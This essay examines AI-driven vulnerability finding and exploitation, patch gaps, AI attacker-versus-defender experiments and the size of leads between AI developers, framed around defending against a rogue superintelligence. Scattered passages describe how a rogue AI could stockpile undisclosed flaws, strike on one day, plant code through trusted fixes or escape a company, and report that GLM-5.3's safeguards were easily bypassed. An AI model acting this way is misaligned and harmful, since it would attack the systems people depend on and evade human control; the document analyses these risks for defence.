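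Companies that use AI on their own code have fixed vulnerabilities much faster. Within three weeks of launching a scanning tool for businesses, Anthropic reported that customers had used it to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos, yet it led to more fixes than Mythos did when its findings could only be reported to others. The comparison is rough because the two sets of flaws may differ in severity. Anthropic's explanation, that these companies did not have to persuade anyone else to accept a fix, is plausible.

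### A published fix can help the attacker

A public fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who has not yet installed it in more danger than before. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. Open-source programs are especially exposed because their makers often publish the corrected code before they ship it. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly. Attackers can still read the corrected code during that time.

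Exploiting this gap used to take scarce expertise. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether it still does, using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The Epoch AI researchers and their colleagues gave the model only what was public when each of six Firefox versions came out, between 17 September and 26 October, and up to 48 hours per version. The model built a working exploit for all six, for about $1,000 each, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. If a user simply visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer.

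The experiment cost more than those figures suggest, because building the test environment and running early trials brought total spending on Firefox to over $100,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. GLM-5.3 failed to break into Google Chrome despite similar spending. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall.

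Keeping code secret is only a partial remedy. In its own tests, Anthropic gave Mythos 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model used eight of them to work out attacks that took full control of the machine. It also built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox fixes.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity tasks. Yet it broke into a browser that Mozilla had spent months strengthening with a better AI, because the latest fixes had not reached users. Mozilla had long regarded eliminating exploits as unrealistic. According to *The zero-days are numbered*, it aimed instead to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, but this one cost a thousand dollars.

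Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public six days before the next release and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, everyone who uses the browser is exposed for four days, even if they update as soon as the release is out. Many organisations take far longer. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. Ament and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster. Anthropic also recommends measures that do not depend on any single fix, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping logs that reveal an intruder.

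Glasswing's head start was short by comparison. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than five months after the programme began. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple methods got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The software industry usually waits 90 days before making a flaw public, so a defender who followed that timetable would have used well over half of the head start on one round of repairs.

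So far attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic's models found. By early November VulnCheck had traced 442 of the year's 93,450 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited only two of the 442. This count includes only published flaws and detected attacks. Attackers do not seem to use most of the flaws available to them, perhaps because older methods still work or because exploiting most flaws would not be profitable. A rogue AI preparing a takeover would not need to profit from its attacks.

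### AI attackers against AI defenders

Most tests of AI hacking measure attack alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether an AI can take over simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A late version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. But these networks are undefended, the AI starts with a foothold inside, and it isn't penalised for setting off alarms. Until AISI adds active defences, as it plans to, its results are evidence only about neglected networks.

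In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of a 15-minute hacking game between two teams of AI agents. The teams had identical computers with security flaws, and each team had one agent to defend its computer and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. Defending agents had full control of their machine, while attacking agents knew only their target's address.

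Of the 46 teams, 25 (54%) fixed at least one flaw and 13 (28%) broke into the other side's computer. But many defenders damaged the services they were supposed to protect. Only 11 teams (24%) fixed a flaw and kept everything running, and only seven (15%) also kept the attacker out. Neither of these stricter rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28%, but with so few matches, the study could have missed a sizeable advantage for either side. Fixing one flaw is also a different achievement from breaking into a computer, so the percentages do not measure who would win a long fight.

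*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment by some of the same researchers, is more useful here because the defender was sometimes much weaker than the attacker. The attacker on its simulated networks was Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a small model from Alias Robotics, the company where most of the researchers work. When alias2-mini was tested as an attacker on eight networks, it captured none of the 164 "flags" (hidden files that prove a break-in), while Opus captured 67. But as a defender on two of these networks, alias2-mini did almost exactly as well as Opus.

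| Defence against Opus 4.6 | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One AI guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One AI on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One AI controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The number of machines the defending AI could access mattered more than its ability. An AI guarding a single machine achieved little because the attacker went through a similar machine next to it. With access to every machine, even the small model could close the openings within minutes. The perfect scores on the larger network are misleading because the defenders got them by making every server unreachable, which would have shut down a real company.

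The small model, Alias2-mini, did worse than Opus on a harder network modelled on a technology company. Both defenders had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and a full description of the network. Opus reduced the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. Alias2-mini noticed the intruder ten times sooner than Opus did, but it failed to change passwords and locked itself out. Against Alias2-mini, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The small model handled routine protection well but could not adapt once the attacker was inside.

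### Would this hold against a rogue superintelligence?

In most of these cases, the defenders had AI at least as good as the attackers'. NCC Group, a security company, considers this a basic advantage of defence, because criminals have to hide while defenders can openly use the most capable models. A rogue superintelligence would reverse this advantage. The evidence about delays in patching should still apply to that case better than the evidence about who finds more flaws, because any attacker able to use a flaw can attack an unpatched computer, and a more capable attacker would only do so sooner.

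Suppose the second-best AI is six months behind the rogue one, and people take three months to install a fix. The weaker AI can already find some flaws, and if people start looking early, they can fix these before the rogue AI attacks. Other flaws take the rogue AI's level of ability to find. Defenders would discover those six months after the rogue AI could, and users would be safe after nine. Installing fixes within a week would cut the nine months to a little over six, but the six-month lag would remain. During that time, people would depend on protections that work against unknown flaws, such as separating important systems from one another or disconnecting them altogether.

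Much of the outcome depends on how many flaws belong to the harder group, and the evidence is mixed. The evidence from Curl suggests there may be few in small, well-checked programs, but the 81 new flaws in Firefox suggest there are still plenty in large ones. Mythos mostly found more mistakes of kinds that human experts already understood, so its record is weak evidence about an AI that could invent new kinds of attack.

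A rogue AI would also behave differently from today's criminals. They usually want money and can go to prison, which may partly explain why they leave so many flaws unexploited. A rogue AI could keep the flaws it finds secret and use them all on the same day. It might also be the model that companies trust to write their fixes, in which case deploying fixes faster would spread its code faster.

A weaker defending AI could therefore succeed if it has months to prepare, access to every important system and people who install its fixes within days, while even a stronger one may fail if software maintainers are slow to act on its reports. Defending is probably easier in cybersecurity than in areas that need physical equipment, because a software fix costs almost nothing to copy and can reach millions of computers overnight, whereas somebody has to manufacture and install every air filter.

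## How far ahead of its rivals is the best AI today?

In late 2026 the best public models from the leading American companies were weeks apart, and the best open-weight models were roughly three to seven months behind them. Both figures depend on the test used, and neither includes models that companies have not released.

### Months, points and win rates

The most common measure of a lead is time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day a closed model (one people can use only through its developer's service) matched an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. Amazon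 Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Companies release models at intervals, so a rival's lag grows by a day every day and then drops when its next model comes out. The lag still varies when measured only on release days. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* measured it at the release of each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones, and it ranged from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

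These lags also measure how long ago the leader reached the rival's current score, whereas the calendar lead is the time the rival will take to catch up, which nobody knows until it has done so. On 3 December the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. Kimi's successors will match that score in 93 days only if Moonshot improves its models as fast as Anthropic did over the previous three months.

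Measured by score, Kimi was 31 points below the leader, but that gap means little without the scale. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that on a different index from the same firm, where the top model scored 60, the best open-weight models were only 6 points behind the leader in April.

Many of the longer-run figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for general ability. Few models are tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The scores have error margins of several points and shift a little whenever Epoch adds new results.

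Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight model scored on average 8 points below the best closed one on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch's estimate of the average lag was only four months, because it counted an open-weight model as caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. If Epoch had required a higher score, the lag would have been six months.

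Task length is easier to interpret. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones and estimated that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8).

Finally, a win rate is how often one model beats another. The evaluator Arena shows people answers from two models and asks which they prefer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. K3 did less well in other comparisons. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Claude Fable 5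 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind when its parameters were released. Win rates are useful to someone choosing a model to buy, but they don't show the size of each win. People could prefer a model for everyday work even if it fails at the few hard tasks that would matter in a conflict.

### How long does the leader stay in front?

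After its release in March 2023, GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days. No later model has held the top score for 100 days. OpenAI's o1 came closest, with 98 days from December 2024, and the median time at the top between February 2024 and June 2026 was about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI.

That makes the race look closer than it was, because Epoch tracked the leading model rather than the leading company. Before o1, the leader for 96 days was o1-mini, also from OpenAI, so the company led for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counted any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so several leads would be longer if only clear improvements counted.

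By October 2026 no company had a clear lead. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on ECI, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which was then seven weeks old. If one of the two leaders had gone rogue that month, the second-best AI would have been about as capable, at least by public scores.

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

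Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between Chinese and American models has been about the same as the gap between open and closed ones. Every model that topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period. The gap was widest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. At its narrowest, it was four months.

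Those figures predate Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had reduced the gap from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. More recent estimates depend heavily on which ability is measured. AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, both look at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does too, using a cybersecurity version of ECI.

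| 2026 | Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| June | General | 6 months | CAISI |
| June | Hacking | 4 months | CAISI |
| July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September | Understanding furniture assembly from photos | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December | General | 3 months | Raschka |

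CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch's figures suggest a longer one. The two groups used different benchmarks and looked at different models, so it is hard to say whether open-weight developers are especially far behind in hacking.

AISI's range is more informative because it comes from two kinds of test. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from four months earlier on narrow hacking tasks, but it only matched one from seven months earlier on simulated networks, where an AI has to carry out a long series of steps. A takeover would also take a very long series of steps, so an average score may understate how far behind the runner-up is.

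In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap was broadly unchanged. Kimi matched Mythos 5, a closed model, on three new simulated networks, though neither could complete the hardest one. Moonshot had released Kimi in October, about four months after Mythos 5 came out in June, and published Kimi's parameters in November.

These trends may not continue. Mozilla estimates that task length is doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. But an earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a line through the lags on one Artificial Analysis index until it reached zero, on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the date seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks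 was almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's calculation gave a lag of 93 days.

### Why tests disagree

Developers can tune a model to a benchmark if they can see the questions, which makes public tests less reliable. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open-weight models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed companies do. If so, most published estimates of the lag are too low, perhaps by several months.

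Another problem is saturation, where the best models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark can no longer separate them. In August 2026 the Chinese lab Z.ai reported that its open-weight GLM-5.3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it trailed both on ExploitBench, where the model has to turn flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. Someone who looked only at that test would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was the best model in the world at hacking.

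### Was Claude Mythos Preview really ahead?

The same problem affected Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic gave to defenders through Project Glasswing in April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The two models were about equally good at hacking in AISI's first results, and some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated.

Epoch AI found two causes for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing partners received. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated. In AISI's tests, the April version completed a simulated network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it.

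Epoch then combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared both models with the trend in the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, but its estimated lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. On this trend, companies would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early November and GPT-5.5's in late July, a difference of about three and a half months of ordinary progress, even though the models were released two weeks apart. The difference could be much smaller or larger, since the intervals are wide and overlap. Epoch is nevertheless clear that Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits.

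The gap in finding flaws may have been small. Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, and the startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided, but the evidence still suggests that a weaker AI can be close to the leader in one skill and months behind in another. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, but skill at building exploits also helps them, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms.

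The lead in exploit-building did not last long. By September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind.

### How rivals catch up

A company that is behind knows which results are possible and can often find out how the leader got them. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. This can give its model some of the stronger model's skill without the company having to repeat all the research behind it. Distillation works only if the company can question the stronger model, so a leader that keeps its best model private also protects its lead.

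Published research also helps rivals catch up. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, Z.ai's GLM-5 uses a technique from its competitor DeepSeek to process only the most relevant parts of a long text. Researchers who change jobs can also bring unpublished knowledge of which ideas worked and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive experiments failed.

A developer can sometimes catch up without training a new model from scratch. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2 and built it on the same base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, the company attributes every improvement to post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's skills and behaviour. Moonshot took a more expensive approach with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. Lambert thinks K3 succeeded by scaling up known methods, whereas DeepSeek's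 earlier R1 succeeded because the company adopted a new method quickly.

Theft could suddenly close the gap, as it nearly does in *AI 2027* when Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models and DeepCent gains access to it. But if the stolen model is the rogue AI, the defenders would be no better off even with two companies having equally capable AIs, because the thief's copy would have the same goals as the attacker.

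Limited computing power is probably the main thing slowing rivals. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. New capacity is doubling every nine months. At that pace, a sevenfold difference takes a little over two years to make up, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Their developers must be getting more out of each chip, renting chips abroad, drawing heavily on the leaders' work, or doing some mix of these. A company that depends on the leaders' work can stay close behind them but will find it harder to overtake them.

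### The models that outsiders cannot see or use

All these measurements count from the date a company releases a model. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and the early version of Mythos Preview shows that a model can be very capable before its launch.

The gap between public release dates can be smaller or larger than the real gap between companies, because a company may finish a model months before releasing it. Suppose a leading company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a rival finishes an equally good model in October and releases it at once. The public lag is three months, but the rival is really nine months behind. If the leader instead releases its model in January, and the rival finishes in April but waits until October to release, the public lag is nine months and the real one is three. For open-weight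 models, the public figures probably understate the gap, because the closed companies have more reason to hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial advantage. Between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the public figures could either understate or overstate it.

Defenders might not be able to use the second-best AI, even if it is nearly as capable as the best. If a rogue AI escaped from one company, the second-best might be an unreleased model at a competitor, whose managers would have to decide whom to help. It could also be a model in another country whose government refused to share it, or an older model on servers that the rogue AI controls. During the first weeks of Glasswing, most of the world's organisations could not use Mythos Preview, even though its developer wanted it to help defenders.

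Defenders without such access have to use public models, and a closed model's developer can refuse their requests or cut them off. Open-weight models are weaker, but defenders can run them on their own computers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In an emergency, a hospital might have to rely on a similar model six months behind the rogue AI, even if another company had an AI nearly as capable as the rogue.

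## Would the lead grow once AI does AI research?

The leading companies' best models are now weeks or months apart, which is a modest difference in ability at the current rate of progress. If AIs take over AI research and make it much faster, the same time gap could mean an enormous difference in ability.

### Why three months could come to mean more

Let *A*(*t*) be the leader's ability at time *t*, on a logarithmic scale, so that each extra point multiplies ability by the same factor. Suppose the follower retraces the leader's path *L* months later. It can do today what the leader could do *L* months ago, so the capability gap is

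*A*(*t*) − *A*(*t* − *L*),

which is just the progress the leader has made in the last *L* months. If ability grows exponentially at a steady rate, *A* rises in a straight line and the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. If growth is faster than exponential, *A* curves upwards and the gap widens even though *L* hasn't changed. If the leader gets stuck on a plateau, the follower draws level *L* months later.

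The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can serve as a rough scale of this kind. Its top score has risen by about 1.6 points a month since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. If we round that up to 2 points a month, a three-month lead is worth 6 points.

Now suppose AI makes research ten times faster, so that the leader gains 20 points a month. The follower still gains only 2 points a month for the first three months, so the gap grows from 6 points to 24, then 42, then 60. After that the follower speeds up too, and the gap stays at 60 points, which is 30 months of progress at the old pace, even though the follower has been three months behind the whole time.

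Measuring AIs by the length of the tasks they can complete gives a similar result. If that length doubles every four months, a follower three months behind can handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader's. If progress were ten times faster and the follower were still three months behind, it could handle tasks only about 1/180 as long.

It is unclear what a 60-point gap would mean in practice. The gap would be two and a half times the one between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and the leader would be far beyond the range where today's benchmarks can tell models apart. The weaker AI might be unable to understand the leader's plans, or the difference might hardly matter because both could solve nearly every problem that came up.

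### From Bostrom to Cotra

This argument rests on a comparison the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Superintelligence* (2014) between the length of the takeoff from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence and the gap between competing projects. A project with a one-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff before its nearest rival started, but would go through nearly all of a twenty-year takeoff alongside that rival. Bostrom thought the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a fast takeoff, because growth would speed up once the AI did most of the work of improving itself.

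Readers soon questioned where the leader's extra speed would come from. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace pointed out that until an AI drives its own improvement, most of the progress comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving about as fast. Christiano added in the same discussion that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. But he agreed that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it surprised most people. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90%.

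In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a technological lead of a few months to a few years could be decisive even in a gradual takeoff, and that the front-runner could probably keep its lead. He withdrew the second claim in early 2021, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas that a project keeps to itself.

He compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The formula describes this case. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

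Suppose a company has 30 secret ideas and its field finds 10 a month, so the company is three months ahead. If everyone starts publishing ten times as many ideas, rivals can catch up in nine days. Faster research therefore widens the gap only if the leader's own AIs produce much of the progress and the company keeps the results private. Kokotajlo thought this could still happen, because a single company might do 30% of the research that mattered even in a takeoff lasting years.

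The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reached a result that seems to contradict Bostrom in a draft on what they call the polarity problem. In their model, the first AI wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second AI's lag plus the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence. The length of takeoff doesn't affect who wins, because they assume it is the same for both AIs.

But fast research would probably shorten the preparations as well. Suppose the second AI is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, while an attack takes 90 days. The defence is ready on day 63, before the attack is complete. If both AIs work ten times faster, the attack takes 9 days and the defence less than one, but the lag is still 60 days, so the attack is complete about 51 days before the defence is ready. With a lag like that, the only defences in place would be those people had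 built beforehand with weaker AIs, which the model leaves out.

Ajeya Cotra, who has led grantmaking on technical AI safety, restated the argument in 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra thinks whichever company is a few months ahead when AIs match human AI researchers has a good chance of quickly building AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Police, armies and auditors would by then need AI to protect people from other AI, and only that company's would be good enough. People might have to rely entirely on one company's AI, such as Claude, to protect them from that same AI.

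Much of Cotra's post is about a company or its chief executive abusing this power, which could happen even with an AI that does exactly as it is told. The consequence is worse if the AI is rogue, because the second-best AI would still exist but be too weak to help, and the only AI strong enough to check the rogue would be another copy of it.

### How fast could AI research become?

If AIs do the research, better AI software means more or better researchers on the same chips, who then improve the software again. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Tom Davidson and others at the research institute Forethought express this as a returns-to-research parameter, *r*. Each time the total research ever done doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles *r* times.

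To double efficiency once more, researchers therefore have to increase the total amount of research done by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). If the number of chips stays the same, they have twice the workforce they had one doubling earlier, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Capability gap at a fixed calendar lead |
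|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Shrinks |
| 1 | The same | Stays constant |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | Widens slowly |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Widens |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | Widens fast |

At an *r* of 1.2, progress is about three times as fast after ten doublings. Progress cannot speed up forever, because *r* falls as software approaches its limits.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden considered values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Progress would slow down at the low end of that range and keep accelerating at the high end. They guessed that a software intelligence explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. The ECI example used a tenfold pace, so by their estimate a gap that large is possible but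 not the most likely outcome. At three times the ordinary pace, a three-month lead would equal nine months of ordinary progress, or 18 points.

Scott Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes an earlier model of Davidson's that gave a slower transition. AIs would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. A company three months behind the leader would be going through this transition alongside it for most of that time.

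Whether the lead grows also depends on which part of the AI industry the AIs speed up. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a feedback loop in software alone from loops that also improve chip technology or automate the whole supply chain. Software research can happen inside one company, so an intelligence explosion there would probably concentrate power in that company or its country. Chip factories rely on machines made by other machines, in a supply chain that goes back to the mines, as Cotra explained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Automating that whole chain would involve many countries and industries, and Davidson and colleagues expect it to spread power more widely.

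In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated a leading and a following economic bloc. In each run the leader got a temporary head start of 3 to 24 months. After that, the technology gap either shrank as knowledge spread or, if AI was improving AI, fed its own growth. Only about a fifth of the runs were heading back to parity, and that share hardly changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly made the divergence more extreme. Of the 2,024 runs in which the leader ended up with 100 times the follower's income, 96% included self-reinforcing AI progress.

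The high rate of divergence is weak evidence that divergence is likely in reality, because Sytsma drew the feedback parameter evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and that range alone makes it positive in about five of every eight runs. The simulation also measures income, not AI ability, and assumes that the AIs do what people want. Its most useful result for this question is that late action rarely worked when AI progress was self-reinforcing. If the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, even a strong effort to cut off the leader's chips and slow its research prevented the 100-fold gap in only 12% of cases, compared with 93% when progress was not self-reinforcing.

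### What could keep the gap small?

AI research requires experiments that run on chips, so a company with a million AI researchers and the same data centres as before cannot test a million times as many ideas. Alexander concedes part of this point in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. About half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so he estimates that making algorithmic progress ten times faster with the same chips would make overall progress only five times faster. That would cut the gap in the ECI example from 60 points to 30.

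He still expects superintelligence about a year after the explosion begins, because AIs doing research could think faster and use chips more efficiently. His group asked human AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra chips, and most said somewhat faster. Their answers are weak evidence for so short a takeoff, because most of the speed in his argument comes from small gains compounding, and the survey question, as he reports it, covers only one step of that compounding.

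A chip shortage would slow the whole race, but it could also lengthen the leader's lead in calendar time. Anthropic describes a scenario of full self-improvement in which only computing power limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In that scenario, a follower with half the leader's chips would take longer than the leader did at every stage, however good its researchers were. This would particularly hurt Chinese companies, which have so far kept up with their American rivals despite having far fewer chips.

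Leaks could narrow the lead. In the ECI example, someone who stole the leader's latest model would gain 30 months of ordinary progress instead of three, so thieves would have far more reason to try. But spies and talkative employees would have less time. Kokotajlo argued that during the Industrial Revolution, secrets had decades to leak from a whole economy, whereas in an AI takeoff they might sit inside one company for a few months. A commenter on his review added that leaks depend on people, who would not speed up along with the research. Kokotajlo agreed, but wasn't sure that this would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

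The followers will also automate their research. If they do so three months after the leader, the gap in the example levels off at 60 points. If they never do, it reaches 114 points after six months and keeps growing.

Followers could automate their research sooner if they could use the leader's AI. Alexander doubts that companies would release many new models during an intelligence explosion, since they would rather use their computing power for more research. Cotra proposes a law requiring companies to put any model they use internally on sale to outsiders, with a third party checking compliance. Followers could then use the leader's best model for their own research as soon as the leader did.

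Such a rule would spread dangerous abilities as quickly as useful ones, and buying access to a rogue AI does not give anyone a second-best AI. The rule would help mainly by letting rivals build their own AIs and letting outsiders test a model before it had spent months privately designing its successor.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 found that AI slowed software developers down on their usual tasks. Cotra said in the 80,000 Hours interview that she did not expect this result to last.

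Anthropic has published the most detailed figures since then. One internal experiment tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions as well as the human researcher had. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

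Claude has sped up research much less than its share of the code would suggest. In August Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company merged, and that this had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. This is about what one would expect, because if the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time and the other 74% had taken as long as before, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, AI would have to do 90% of the work in no time to make research ten times faster, since the slow tasks left to humans limit the overall speed.

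With a speed-up of less than two, a three-month lead is worth less than six months of unassisted progress. This is consistent with the close race between the leading companies' public models, though their unreleased models could be further apart. We can't infer from it how much a lead would be worth if AI took over the remaining human tasks. AI's share of the work, which grew from under 1% to 26% in six months, could become most of the work within another year, or it could stall at the tasks that are hardest to hand over. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

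### Slowing down to keep the gap small

Several people who expect an intelligence explosion want to slow it down, mainly to gain time for safety work. Slower progress also makes any given lead smaller.

Kokotajlo's group goes furthest, recommending a verified US–Chinese slowdown called Plan A. It would ban rapid intelligence explosions and delay superintelligence until about 2040. Companies would also have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres. In the formula, the ban would make *A* less steep and the publishing requirement would reduce *L*. Kokotajlo expects other companies and countries to catch up as a natural result.

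Under Plan A, the world would keep building chips during the slowdown. If the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times the computing power and move even faster. Plan A would therefore place new data centres where the other side could destroy them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

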